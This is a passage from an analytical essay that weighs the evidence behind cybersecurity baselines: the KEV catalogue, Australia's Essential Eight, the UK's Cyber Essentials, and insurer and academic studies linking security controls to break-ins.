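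Some of the gap may predate the catalogue. A 2019 directive already required agencies to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems. Many agencies are also large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster. If agencies fixed unlisted flaws just as quickly, the catalogue would explain little of the gap. Edwards does not make that comparison or report the gap before the catalogue began in November 2021.

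The comparison could also understate the catalogue's effect. CISA encourages everyone to use the catalogue, and when companies choose to follow it, the gap between agencies and the rest narrows. A small gap might then mean that the catalogue works for both groups. Data from before the catalogue began would separate these explanations.

Bitsight's scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only flaws visible from the internet, so they provide almost no evidence about office laptops or internal servers.

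### CISA's own figures

CISA reports that federal agencies fixed more than 12 million "KEV findings" in 2022 and 2023. A finding is presumably one flaw on one machine, so installing a single update on 10,000 laptops could count as 10,000 fixed findings. The total is evidence that agencies did a lot of patching, but it doesn't measure what share of the problem they dealt with or how much they would have patched anyway. CISA also says that state and local governments using its free scanning service had 31 per cent fewer listed flaws exposed for longer than 45 days.

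In January 2025 CISA published a larger study, of 7,791 organisations enrolled in the scanning service. The average number of exploitable services per organisation, such as remote-login programs left open to the internet, fell from 12 to about 8, and the time taken to fix critical KEVs halved. These are large improvements, but organisations choose to enrol, and those that do are probably more interested in security than others. The study had no similar group outside the service, so nobody can tell how much would have improved anyway. Its results also don't separate the effect of the catalogue from that of the scan reports, which list what each organisation should fix.

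Changes in which organisations are enrolled could also affect the average. If 100 organisations have 12 exploitable services each and another 100 join with 4 each, the average falls to 8 even if no one closes a service. CISA's earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, avoided this problem by following nearly 3,500 organisations that had all enrolled before April 2022, and also found positive trends. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

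### How the backlog can grow while organisations patch more

Help Net Security reports that, in Verizon's latest figures, some 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of catalogued flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon blames a steep increase in the number of flaws, including those in the catalogue.

The 43-day median must either cover a narrower group, such as the flaws that organisations did fix, or count machines separately, because organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of all the flaws. It therefore isn't comparable with Edwards's 174 days, which accounts for flaws that stayed open. Verizon's sample of organisations may also have changed between the two years.

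An organisation can fix more flaws even as the percentage it fixes falls. Suppose it had 100 listed flaws last year and fixed 38, leaving 62. This year it has 160 and fixes 42, or 26 per cent. That is about 10 per cent more fixes, but 118 flaws remain open. When the percentage fixed falls from 38 to 26, the number of fixes still rises if the number of listed flaws grows by more than 46 per cent (38 ÷ 26 = 1.46).

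Delays lengthen for the same reason. If a team can fix ten flaws a week and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week and passes 100 within a year. If the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a new one will then wait about ten weeks, even though the team is working as fast as before. The team can avoid this delay for the most dangerous flaws by fixing them first and leaving the others, as BOD 26-04 tells agencies to do. The overall percentage might not improve under such a policy, even if the organisation became safer.

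Verizon's figures show that organisations had not fully fixed most of the listed flaws they had, and that the catalogue gives them less help in deciding what to fix first as it grows. Neither finding shows that the catalogue has failed.

### A list that starts after the attacks

CISA can list a flaw only after someone has used it. How much this delay matters depends partly on the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use. Mandiant's 2026 report put the average at minus seven days, meaning that first use came a week before the patch.

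An average like this can be negative even when attackers first use most flaws after the patch. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after their patches come out, and first use one, a zero-day, 115 days before its patch. The average is (9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10, or minus seven days. An organisation that patched everything within four days would still have fixed nine of the ten before attackers used them. Averages for a recent year can also be too low, because they leave out flaws that attackers have yet to use.

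CISA's older figures show that attackers were using half of the exploited flaws within two days and three quarters within 28. Cutting a deadline from two weeks to three days would therefore put the fix ahead of the first attack for at most a quarter of these flaws, those first used between the third day and the fourteenth. A three-day deadline would still be too late for about half of them.

But a particular organisation is rarely the first to be attacked. If a spy agency uses a zero-day against five ministries and criminals use it against 5,000 companies a month later, the time to exploit is negative, but patching within two weeks would still have protected nearly all the victims. The time to exploit therefore exaggerates how often patching comes too late. A more useful measure would be the share of break-ins through a flaw that happen after the victim could reasonably have fixed it.

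The catalogue also adds a delay. In Edwards's data, flaws with a one-week deadline had typically been public for six months when CISA listed them, and those with a three-week deadline for ten months. Some were old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit. For others, the evidence may have reached CISA late. Garrity of VulnCheck says that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before a flaw enters the catalogue. VulnCheck has an interest in saying this because it sells intelligence about exploited flaws. But if CISA demands stronger evidence than VulnCheck does, the claim is compatible with CISA's promise to act within 24 hours.

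BOD 26-04 makes deadlines less dependent on KEV listing, since an unlisted flaw can now get a three-day deadline. But no deadline can help against a zero-day until the vendor has written a patch.

### The missing count of break-ins

These figures from CISA, Edwards and Verizon measure exposure, and none of them links fixing listed flaws to the number of compromises. Exposure is far more common than compromise. Edwards found that 35.3 per cent of organisations had at least one listed flaw visible from the internet during 2023, while only about 1 per cent of businesses in the UK government's survey reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks. The two populations differ and many break-ins go unnoticed, but most organisations with a listed flaw are probably not broken into. Halving the number of exposed flaws could therefore prevent many break-ins or very few, depending on whether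 attackers would have exploited the flaws that were fixed.

Insurers are better placed to link patching to break-ins, because they can compare their customers' patching speed with their claims. The federal government could do this too, since CISA already collects agencies' patching records and incident reports. A useful study would compare agencies that fixed listed flaws quickly with similar agencies that were slow, counting break-ins by every route. Agencies suffer few serious break-ins in a year, so the study would probably need several years of data.

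The new forensic checks could supply some of the missing data. If agencies report the results to CISA, it will know how often machines with a listed flaw already had an intruder, and whether that happened less often where agencies patched sooner. The number of known compromises may well rise at first, because agencies will be looking for intruders they would previously have missed.

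## Baseline programmes: the Essential Eight and Cyber Essentials

Baseline programmes cover more kinds of attack than a catalogue of exploited flaws, which doesn't help against a stolen password or a malicious email attachment. Each programme is a short official list of controls against the most common attacks. Australia's Essential Eight and the UK's Cyber Essentials have both run for years. Supporters say that the first four Australian controls stop 85 per cent of targeted intrusions, that the British controls deal with 99 per cent of vulnerabilities, and that organisations with the British certificate make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The first two figures are judgements about what the controls would do if they worked as written. The third comes from comparing real organisations, which may differ in many ways besides the certificate.

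### From 35 strategies to eight

The Essential Eight began as advice on keeping intruders away from sensitive government information. In 2010, Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), ranked 35 measures by effectiveness in *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions*. It based the ranking on reported incidents and on weaknesses its staff found when they tested government networks. DSD aimed the advice at attacks that start with an email tailored to persuade one person to open an attachment or follow a link. Malicious code then runs on that person's computer, spreads to other machines and sends data out.

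The top four measures were patching applications, patching operating systems, limiting the number of people with administrator rights, and application whitelisting, which lets only approved programs run. In April 2013 the government made these four mandatory for its agencies, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The directorate, by then renamed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), issued the Essential Eight in February 2017 and a scale for measuring progress that June. Since July 2022 most central government bodies have had to adopt all eight.

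The four additions reflect a wider range of threats. MFA ranked only 16th of the 35 strategies in 2011, and backups weren't on the list. Backups matter a great deal to a victim of ransomware, though they don't help against a spy who copies files.

The table lists the Essential Eight and the attack step each one mainly hinders. The last column gives the share of government entities that had reached the required standard, Maturity Level Two, as reported in the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

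| Strategy | Step it hinders | How | At Level Two or above, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Running malicious code | Removes flaws in browsers, PDF readers, online services and so on | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | Running malicious code, sometimes spreading | Removes flaws in the underlying system | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Logging in and spreading | Makes a stolen password insufficient | 34% |
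| Restrict administrative privileges | Spreading | Gives an intruder fewer powerful accounts to take over | 46% |
| Application control (whitelisting) | Running malicious code, at any stage | Blocks programs that nobody has approved | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Running malicious code | Blocks small programs hidden in documents | 81% |
| User application hardening | Running malicious code | Turns off risky features in everyday software | 49% |
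| Regular backups | None | Helps the victim recover | 67% |

Each strategy has maturity levels from zero to three, and an organisation's overall level is that of its weakest strategy. The Australian Signals Directorate requires an organisation at Level One to patch an internet-facing service within 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists. Level Two adds phishing-resistant MFA, extends application control to internet-facing servers and removes administrator access unused for 45 days. Level Three is for organisations that expect more capable attackers. CyberCX sells help with the programme, and its guide *Unlocking the Essential Eight* acknowledges that even Level Three won't stop an attacker who is willing to spend enough.

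Even at Level One, these rules would have required the American agency in the GeoServer case to patch its servers more than a week before the intruders arrived. At Level Two, application control might also have stopped the web shells from running. But these are judgements made in hindsight about controls the agency had not installed, and the 85 per cent figure is based on judgements of the same kind.

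### Where the 85 per cent came from

In 2010 the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD) wrote that at least 70 per cent of the targeted intrusions it had responded to in 2009 "could have been prevented" by the first four strategies. Its *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011) repeated this and added that the four, adopted as a package, would have prevented at least 85 per cent of the intrusions DSD responded to in 2010.

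DSD therefore counted intrusions from a single year that had succeeded or at least called for a response, and its staff judged how many the four controls would have prevented. DSD did not compare agencies with and without the controls, or measure break-ins before and after anyone adopted them.

The wording then changed. In its 2012 version, the Defence Signals Directorate (2012) applied the 85 per cent to intrusions in 2011 and specified that these involved "unsophisticated techniques". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) kept that qualification but dropped the year, so a count of past cases read as if it applied at any time. A government explanation of the mandate, the Australian Signals Directorate's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, stated that the four "will mitigate at least 85%" of intrusion techniques.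 Counting techniques can give a different figure from counting intrusions. If nine intrusions use one technique and a tenth uses another, blocking the common technique stops 90 per cent of the intrusions but only half of the techniques.

The largest change came from outside the agency, when Lewis (2013) wrote in *Raising the Bar for Cybersecurity* that organisations adopting the four measures "saw risk fall by 85 percent". Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, presented DSD's estimate of what would have happened as a result that adopters had observed. He also took DSD's figures as evidence that the strategies had become more effective over time, although DSD had called their effectiveness "unchanged". The estimate rose from 70 to 85 per cent because DSD judged a different year's intrusions, so the rise may show only that more of that year's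 intrusions were simple.

Lewis does report one result from controls in use. At an Australian government department, the four measures together stopped all 327 intrusion attempts in 2011, while traditional security products missed 287 of them. This is better evidence than the 85 per cent, because the controls had to work on real machines. However, the result comes from an interview with an official and a press article, and the department could count only the attempts it knew about.

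### What the 85 per cent leaves out

The Defence Signals Directorate (DSD)'s *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) reports that the agency's operations centre had responded to thousands of intrusions since early 2010. That is a large sample, but a selective one. Like Verizon and Mandiant, DSD could judge only intrusions that somebody had noticed, which probably favours simple ones. Most of the cases would also have come from agencies without the controls. If no agency had the full package in 2010, that year's intrusions could not have shown it failing.

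The estimate also assumes that the controls work as written, which is a demanding assumption for application whitelisting. In its detailed guidance, the Cyber Security Operations Centre's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014), ASD warned that whitelisting holds back low to moderately sophisticated intrusions only with a suitable product and the right settings. It also pointed out that preventing staff from installing new software is not whitelisting. Some organisations seem to have been unsure which controls they had in place. In CERT Australia's *Cyber Crime and Security Survey Report 2013* (2013), 79 per cent of organisations said they were implementing the top four, yet relatively few used whitelisting, which is one of the four.

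Finally, the estimate assumes that an intruder who is blocked gives up. A rough way to allow for these last two assumptions is to multiply:

share of intrusions prevented = share the controls should block × share of those in which the controls work × share of blocked intruders who give up

If the controls work in 80 per cent of the cases they should block, and half of the blocked intruders give up, the reduction in break-ins is 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 34 per cent. The 80 per cent and the half are invented for illustration, and only the 85 per cent comes from DSD's count. Quoting 85 per cent as the reduction in break-ins assumes that the controls always work and that every blocked intruder gives up.

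### How many Australian agencies comply

Only 22 per cent of government entities had reached Level Two on all eight strategies by June 2025, according to ASD, up from 15 per cent in 2024 but below the 25 per cent of 2023. The figures come from a survey in which entities assess themselves. 180 of the 192 entities surveyed replied, so about 40 reported reaching the required level.

In November 2023 ASD made Level Two harder to reach, partly by ruling out weak second factors such as security questions, so the drop in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse. The share of entities at Level Two for MFA fell from 54 to 23 per cent within a year, even though many of them were presumably using the same login methods as before. Anyone who tracked break-ins by maturity level across those years would be comparing entities held to different standards.

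Entities that do well on one strategy tend to do well on the others. If performance on each strategy were independent, the percentages in the table imply that less than 1 per cent of entities would have reached Level Two on all eight, but 22 per cent had. Reaching Level Two on all eight therefore probably reflects general advantages, such as money, skilled staff and modern equipment. In the survey, 59 per cent of entities said that old technology had made the Essential Eight harder to implement. Any lower rate of break-ins among Level Two entities could be due to these advantages just as plausibly as to the eight controls.

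Self-assessment may also make the results look better than they are. An entity that can't meet a requirement may count a substitute, called a compensating control, if it gives equal protection. ANAO checked this at the Department of Parliamentary Services, which runs the computers in Parliament House and suffered a serious incident in 2019. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department relied on substitutes for seven of the eight strategies, and that all seven sets fell short. One department can't show how common this is, but the outside auditor reached a harsher conclusion than the survey's method would have required.

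Earlier audits were also discouraging. iTnews' *Fed agencies cop mass fail in core systems cyber review* reports that one of 18 entities in an ANAO review met the required standard on all eight controls. ANAO considered that standard equivalent to Level Three, which is stricter than today's requirement. iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* reports that the auditors had found no significant improvement over time.

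More recent results are somewhat better. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026) lists 39 open findings about IT security at 27 of the largest entities, down from 52 a year earlier. The audits covered only the systems that matter to an entity's accounts, so they didn't test the Essential Eight directly. The audit office attributes the fall mainly to entities acting on its recommendations.

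Australian compliance is much higher than 22 per cent when measured against the government's wider security rules. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that 92 per cent of entities were rated "Effective" overall under those rules, and 79 per cent were rated "Effective" for technology security.

### Do agencies at higher levels suffer fewer break-ins?

ASD responded to 408 incidents reported by government entities in 2024–25, compared with 406 the year before. It gives these as totals and doesn't name entities in its posture report, because details of their defences could help attackers choose targets. Outsiders therefore can't match incidents to maturity levels. The flat total is a weak test of the programme, since only about a dozen more entities reached Level Two that year.

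ASD holds both the survey answers and the incident reports, so it could make the comparison itself, but simply counting reported incidents would mislead because organisations must report incidents to ASD at Level Two but not at Level One. Only 35 per cent of entities said they reported at least half of the incidents they saw. If two agencies each had ten incidents, and the one at Level Two reported all ten while the other reported three, the better-defended agency would appear more than three times as likely to be attacked. A fair comparison would need the same team to look for intruders in both groups.

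### Cyber Essentials and the 99 per cent

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the organisation's systems. Organisations renew the certificate every year.

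The main technical evidence for the controls is a 2015 study by Such and colleagues. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites it as showing that the controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet, and that none was mitigated without them.

A real firm gets this protection only if it follows the five controls. One of them is to install security updates, which firms often do late, as the patching records of federal agencies and Verizon's 13,000 organisations showed. The gap between 0 and 99 per cent also exaggerates what a typical firm would gain by joining the scheme, because few businesses start with no firewall, no updates and no antivirus software.

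DSIT writes that the controls "stop up to 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities", which readers could easily mistake for a share of attacks. Attackers have been seen trying to exploit only about 6 per cent of published flaws. If the vulnerabilities in the study were typical of the register, the 1 per cent that the controls missed could include anything from none to a sixth of the flaws under attack. The result also leaves out break-ins that don't use a software flaw, such as those that begin with a stolen password. It does suggest that five simple controls cover most software flaws.

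### Fewer insurance claims

Supporters of Cyber Essentials also cite 92 per cent fewer insurance claims among organisations with its controls. DSIT's evaluation gives 80 per cent, a figure from the 2023 annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security agency. The 80 per cent is based on 2022 claims and compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92 per cent may come from a later year's claims.

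Using the same policy for both groups is a strength because it removes differences in what the insurance covers. But selection effects remain, because firms that get certified probably take more care in other ways too.

How firms got their insurance may also affect how many claims they make. Cyber Essentials comes with cyber liability cover at no extra cost, and a firm insured this way could forget it has a policy. A firm that bought its own policy is likely to remember it after a break-in, and may have bought it because it expected trouble. If many firms in the certified group got their cover with the certificate, the group would make fewer claims even with the same number of break-ins.

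The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of policies and claims behind them. Suppose each group has 10,000 policies and the uncertified firms make 50 claims. Ten claims from the certified firms would be an 80 per cent reduction and four would be a 92 per cent reduction, a difference of only six claims. Even so, selection would have to be very strong to produce a fivefold gap by itself. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that certified firms have fewer costly incidents, though not that certification causes all of the difference. Insurers' studies of individual controls face the same problem.

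### What the impact evaluation measured

In July 2023, DSIT commissioned a research company, Pye Tait Consulting, to evaluate the scheme's impact. The researchers surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never held one. They also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders, wrote three case studies and reviewed existing evidence. The 99 and 80 per cent figures come from that existing evidence.

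Most of the survey's own results are opinions. Among certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding of security, which the researchers attributed to probable overconfidence. Since confidence was similarly high without the scheme, the certificate holders' confidence isn't good evidence that the scheme works.

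The survey's nearest measure of incidents was a question about suppliers. Only 8 per cent of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage the risk from their suppliers, and 57 per cent found it too hard to tell. Neither figure is evidence against the scheme, because a single firm has too few serious incidents to notice a trend.

Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. If so, certification itself may prevent few break-ins, even if the controls prevent many. The researchers doubt these answers, and some interviewees said that certification had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Among 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a different and broader security certificate, but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent met only some of the five controls. Joining the scheme would presumably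 have led such organisations to adopt more of the controls.

The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35 per cent, was that a government contract required it. These firms didn't choose the scheme out of concern for security, so they should differ less from uncertified firms than firms that volunteered do. Researchers could run a better test by comparing their break-ins with those of similar suppliers whose contracts didn't require certification.

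### The defenders' reply

Defenders of both programmes can fairly object to judging them against attackers they weren't built to stop. DSIT describes Cyber Essentials as protection against the most common attacks from the internet, including those by people with little expertise using tools anyone can download. ASD argued in its 2014 guidance that agencies with weak defences were likely to fall to unsophisticated intrusions, and that cleaning up afterwards took money and staff away from harder problems. On this view, a skilled spy getting past the Essential Eight doesn't discredit it.

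This is a good answer to anyone who expects a baseline to stop everything, but it also narrows the claim. A programme that stops most simple attacks reduces total compromise only to the extent that simple attacks cause it and attackers don't switch to other methods. DSD's cases are awkward here because they were targeted intrusions by people who wanted particular information, and some of those people may have used simple methods only because those methods worked.

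Lewis made the same point in 2013, asking why anyone would mount a sophisticated attack on a network that a simple one could enter. He expected that if most companies adopted the controls, many criminals would drop out, while advanced opponents would spend more and find new techniques. If he was right, how much the controls reduce compromise depends on how many attackers are in each group. DSD's count of unsophisticated intrusions doesn't measure this, because both groups would have used the same methods while those worked.

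## Comparing organisations with stronger and weaker controls

Insurers, security companies and academics have compared thousands of organisations to find out whether those with better defences suffer fewer incidents. Their studies are the most direct evidence on the third link in the argument, that closing common attack routes reduces the number of compromises an organisation suffers. The studies agree fairly well on which controls are associated with fewer incidents, but it is much less certain how many incidents those controls prevent.

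### From no answer to a ranking

In 2021 Woods and Böhme gathered academic studies to find out which security measures reduce harm. They concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". In *Existing Evidence for the Effectiveness of Prompt Vulnerability Patching*, Maimon (2019) searched six academic databases and found no experiments or near-experiments published between 2000 and 2016 on whether prompt patching prevents cybercrime.

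Woods and Seymour were more hopeful in their 2024 review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. They drew on newer studies and included industry reports, many of which used insurance claims that academics rarely see. From 18 studies they took 128 coefficients, which measure how strongly a control or weakness was associated with better or worse outcomes. The studies' methods differed too much for an average to mean much, so they grouped similar controls and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit) came first, and patching speed came second.

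Woods and Seymour have both worked for Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims report is one of the 18 studies, but they declare no conflict of interest in their article. They note that an IT team can carry out the top-ranked measures using free public guidance, which offers some reassurance about commercial bias. But Coalition markets its insurance as a way to prevent attacks, so it gains if people believe prevention works.

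A bigger problem is that the studies overlap. Two of the main results on patching speed came from the insurance broker Marsh, working with a different scanning company each time, and a third came from Marsh alone. All three probably drew on many of the same claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The top category also covers measures as different as closing network ports, hiding software version numbers and simplifying computer systems, and a firm can't tell from the ranking which of these to do first. Woods and Seymour add that researchers study what they can easily measure. Scans from the internet reveal web servers and login pages but not what happens inside a network, so internal controls had fewer chances to rank highly.

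Woods and Seymour also suggest that government support for patching, including the KEV catalogue, may partly explain why patching did so well. That is plausible, but the studies compared organisations' patching without testing how much the catalogue contributed to it. A year later, the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argued that policymakers still couldn't compare measures by how much they reduce harm.

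### What the insurance ratios mean

Marsh McLennan (2023), Marsh's parent company, matched its records of cyber insurance claims with questionnaires in which organisations described their own security. For each control it calculated a simple ratio:

ratio = share of organisations without the control that had a claim ÷ share of organisations with it that had a claim

Coalition made similar comparisons among its own policyholders. The table combines results from both, most of them as Woods and Seymour report them.

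| Weakness | Source of claims | Likelihood of a claim, compared with organisations without the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening (secure standard settings on servers and other systems) | Marsh | 5.58 times |
| Software that its vendor no longer supports | Coalition | 3.69 times |
| A Fortinet remote-access device exposed to the internet | Coalition | 3 times |
| No special controls on powerful accounts | Marsh | 2.92 times |
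| No monitoring of laptops and other endpoints | Marsh | 2.23 times |
| High-severity flaws not patched within seven days | Marsh | about 2 times |
| No security training | Marsh | 1.76 times |
| No email filtering | Marsh | 1.56 times |
| At least one critical flaw left unfixed | Coalition | 1.33 times |

Claims are rare, so even a large ratio can mean few extra claims. About 1.5 per cent of Coalition's policyholders made a claim in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If that were the rate for firms with no unfixed critical flaw, the rate for firms with one would be about 2 per cent. Even if the flaw caused the whole difference, about 200 firms would have to fix theirs to prevent one claim a year. The ratio may be this low partly because attackers never use most critical flaws. It might well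 be higher for unfixed flaws in the KEV catalogue.

Selection is the more serious difficulty. A control that does nothing can still have an impressive ratio if well-run firms are more likely to adopt it. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 well-run firms, of which 1 per cent claim each year, and 1,000 badly run firms, of which 4 per cent do. A useless control is used by 800 of the well-run firms and 100 of the badly run ones. The 900 firms with the control make 12 claims, a rate of 1.3 per cent. The 1,100 firms without it make 38, a rate of 3.5 per cent. The control's ratio is therefore 2.6, which is better than Marsh's result for patching within seven days.

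A large ratio is harder to explain by selection. The useless control could never have a ratio above 4, because the badly run firms are only four times as risky as the others. For selection to explain all of hardening's 5.58 ratio, hidden differences between firms would have to multiply the risk of a claim by at least 5.58. That is possible, but it is a demanding condition. There is also a good technical reason to expect hardening to work, since attackers cannot break in through a service that has been switched off.

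Chance may have inflated the figure, though, because Marsh analysed hundreds of capabilities and techniques, and the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Marsh also tested controls one at a time, so each ratio partly reflects any other controls the same firms had. Multiplying the ratios for hardening, controls on powerful accounts, endpoint monitoring and fast patching would imply that a firm with all four is over 70 times less likely to make a claim, which is implausible. Multi-factor authentication had the lowest ratio of the controls Marsh tested, which is surprising given how well it protects individual accounts.

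Marsh also did not specify in its announcement when organisations filled in the questionnaires. If some did so after a claim, they may have described controls they bought because of that claim, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

Finally, the ratios average over organisations that face very different amounts of attack. *Cyber Risk Structure*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro, found that how heavily an organisation was attacked was the strongest indicator of damage, and that exposure mattered more where attacks were heavier. If so, closing a route benefits some firms more than average and others hardly at all.

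### Size and patching at web hosting companies

In the hosting study in Woods and Seymour's review, size explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and security indicators added only 3 percentage points. The study's original results are more favourable to security than these figures seem to suggest.

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, studied 1,259 companies that sell shared hosting, in which many websites run on one server. They sampled up to 500 sites from each company and checked them for 15 signs of good or bad security, such as whether the software was up to date. They also counted how many of each company's sites appeared on lists of phishing or malware sites in the second half of 2016.

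The security indicators added 3 points for malware and 5 for phishing. Size was bound to explain most of the variation, because the median company hosted about 10,000 sites and the largest hosted 33 million. Security accounted for 10 per cent of the remaining variation for malware and 19 per cent for phishing. Among companies of the same size, the model predicted that the best tenth on one measure, web application security, would have about a quarter as many phishing sites as the worst tenth.

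Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues give a good reason not to credit patching with this fourfold difference. They first found that companies with more outdated content management systems (programs such as WordPress that people use to build websites) had more phishing. When they took into account how many sites had such a system at all, the result reversed, and outdated systems were associated with less phishing. Having a content management system seemed to be the problem, whether or not it was up to date.

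Because of this, the team stopped treating the 15 signs as separate causes. They combined them into four broader scores using factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together. The web application score depends mainly on three kinds of software, including content management systems. A site gets 0 for an outdated version, 1 for an up-to-date or hidden version, and 2 for not having the software. A hosting company that never patches anything can therefore still score well if its customers run simple websites. The fourfold difference is good evidence that something about a company's software affects abuse, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from patching and how much from having less software to attack.

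### Comparing a firm with itself

Following the same firms over time can reduce selection effects. *The Effects of Security Management on Security Events* (Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman, 2017) uses a security monitoring firm's daily data on 480 of the 500 largest US companies, covering 294 days from July 2014. The data include the number of open ports with known vulnerabilities at each company and four signs of trouble, such as traffic between the company and a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, and closing unneeded ones takes little effort.

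In simplified form, their model was:

log-odds of an event = company's usual level + day's usual level + usual level for that type of event + β × log(open ports + 1)

The first term allows for anything about a company that stays the same, such as its industry or its appeal to criminals. The second allows for days when attacks rise everywhere. With both accounted for, β mostly measures how strongly having more open ports than usual on a given day is linked to a company having more trouble that day.

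Without the company term, β was 0.636. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling the number of open ports was associated with 55 per cent higher odds of an event. With the company term, β fell to 0.252, or 19 per cent higher odds. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the drop suggests that much of the apparent effect of open ports came from lasting differences between companies. The insurers' ratios don't adjust for such differences, so they may be too high by a similar margin.

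The remaining effect was clear. It was strongest for suspicious traffic leaving the company and weaker for botnet activity, where doubling the number of open ports was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds. Nagle and colleagues found no clear link for malware when they tested it alone, possibly because malware events were so rare in the data.

Following the same company doesn't remove every alternative explanation. Malicious software can open ports itself, in which case the intrusion came first. A company that connects a newly bought subsidiary to its network may gain open ports and infected machines on the same day. The signs of trouble are also traffic patterns seen from outside, and many may each reflect a single infected laptop that never led to a loss. Even so, following the same company gives stronger evidence than comparing different firms, and the result supports the review's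 top-ranked measure.

### Testing the Israeli result

Gandal and colleagues dealt with selection differently in their study of Israeli firms, where those with the six basic controls reported more incidents. Raw results from other surveys are similarly unhelpful. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) examined a survey of Canadian businesses, 18 per cent of which had an incident in 2021, and found that firms with no security measures were no more likely to report one than firms with some.

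In Israel, firms with all six controls were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have an incident, after allowing for size, industry and internet use. When the researchers used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government directive as an instrumental variable, the estimate became a reduction of 37.9 points.

This is a striking reversal, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 22.1 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. Gandal and colleagues also counted how many of the survey's 20 controls each firm had. Firms with all six basic controls had 18 on average, and the others had 13. By this method, going from 13 controls to 18 lowered the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent, a drop of 23 points. The earlier method gave a drop of 38 points for the same average difference in controls.

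Both estimates come from the same 6-point gap between implementers and other firms. One method attributes the whole gap to the six basic controls, and the other spreads it over all 20. The data don't show which method is right, so the estimated effect depends heavily on which one the researchers chose.

The researchers also did not separately measure the well-known fall from 80 to 42 per cent among the riskiest firms. Their model starts with a base rate of 26 per cent and adds points for each risk factor, such as high revenue or use of cloud services, until it reaches 80. It then subtracts 38 points if the firm has the six controls, whatever its other characteristics. A firm with none of the risk factors would therefore go from 26 per cent to minus 12 per cent, which is impossible. Economists often accept such predictions from a linear model because it can still estimate an average effect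 reasonably well.

Among firms with all six basic controls, 47 per cent of those that had implemented the directive had handled an incident, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The 38-point estimate assumes that implementing the directive affected incidents only through these controls, in which case the two rates should have been similar. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since many of the others may have installed their controls after an attack. It could equally mean that firms that implemented the directive were safer for reasons besides having the controls. The survey didn't record when firms installed each control, so it can't separate these explanations.

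The second explanation is plausible because of how the researchers interpret their instrument. They take a firm's claim of full implementation as a sign of vigilance, without assuming that the firm followed the directive line by line, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt more controls. But a vigilant firm probably also runs the same controls better, for example by installing updates within days instead of months. Woods and Seymour concluded that how well an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. If they are right, some of the 38 points come from careful management, and a firm that just bought the six controls would gain less.

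Counting failed attempts as incidents can also bias the comparison in either direction. A tool that detects more attacks gives staff more to handle, while one that blocks attacks automatically gives them less, even if neither changes the number of break-ins. Too few firms reported harm for the researchers to repeat the analysis with a stricter outcome.

The direction of the effect still fits what Nagle and colleagues found using other methods, but the 38-point figure is too uncertain to use in planning.

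### Newer insurance data

By 2025, most organisations in Marsh's data had the standard controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91 per cent used endpoint detection and response, software that monitors machines for signs of attack, up from 82 per cent in 2023. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent. Setting a target is easier than meeting it, however, and in 2023 only 24 per cent had patched high-severity flaws within seven days.

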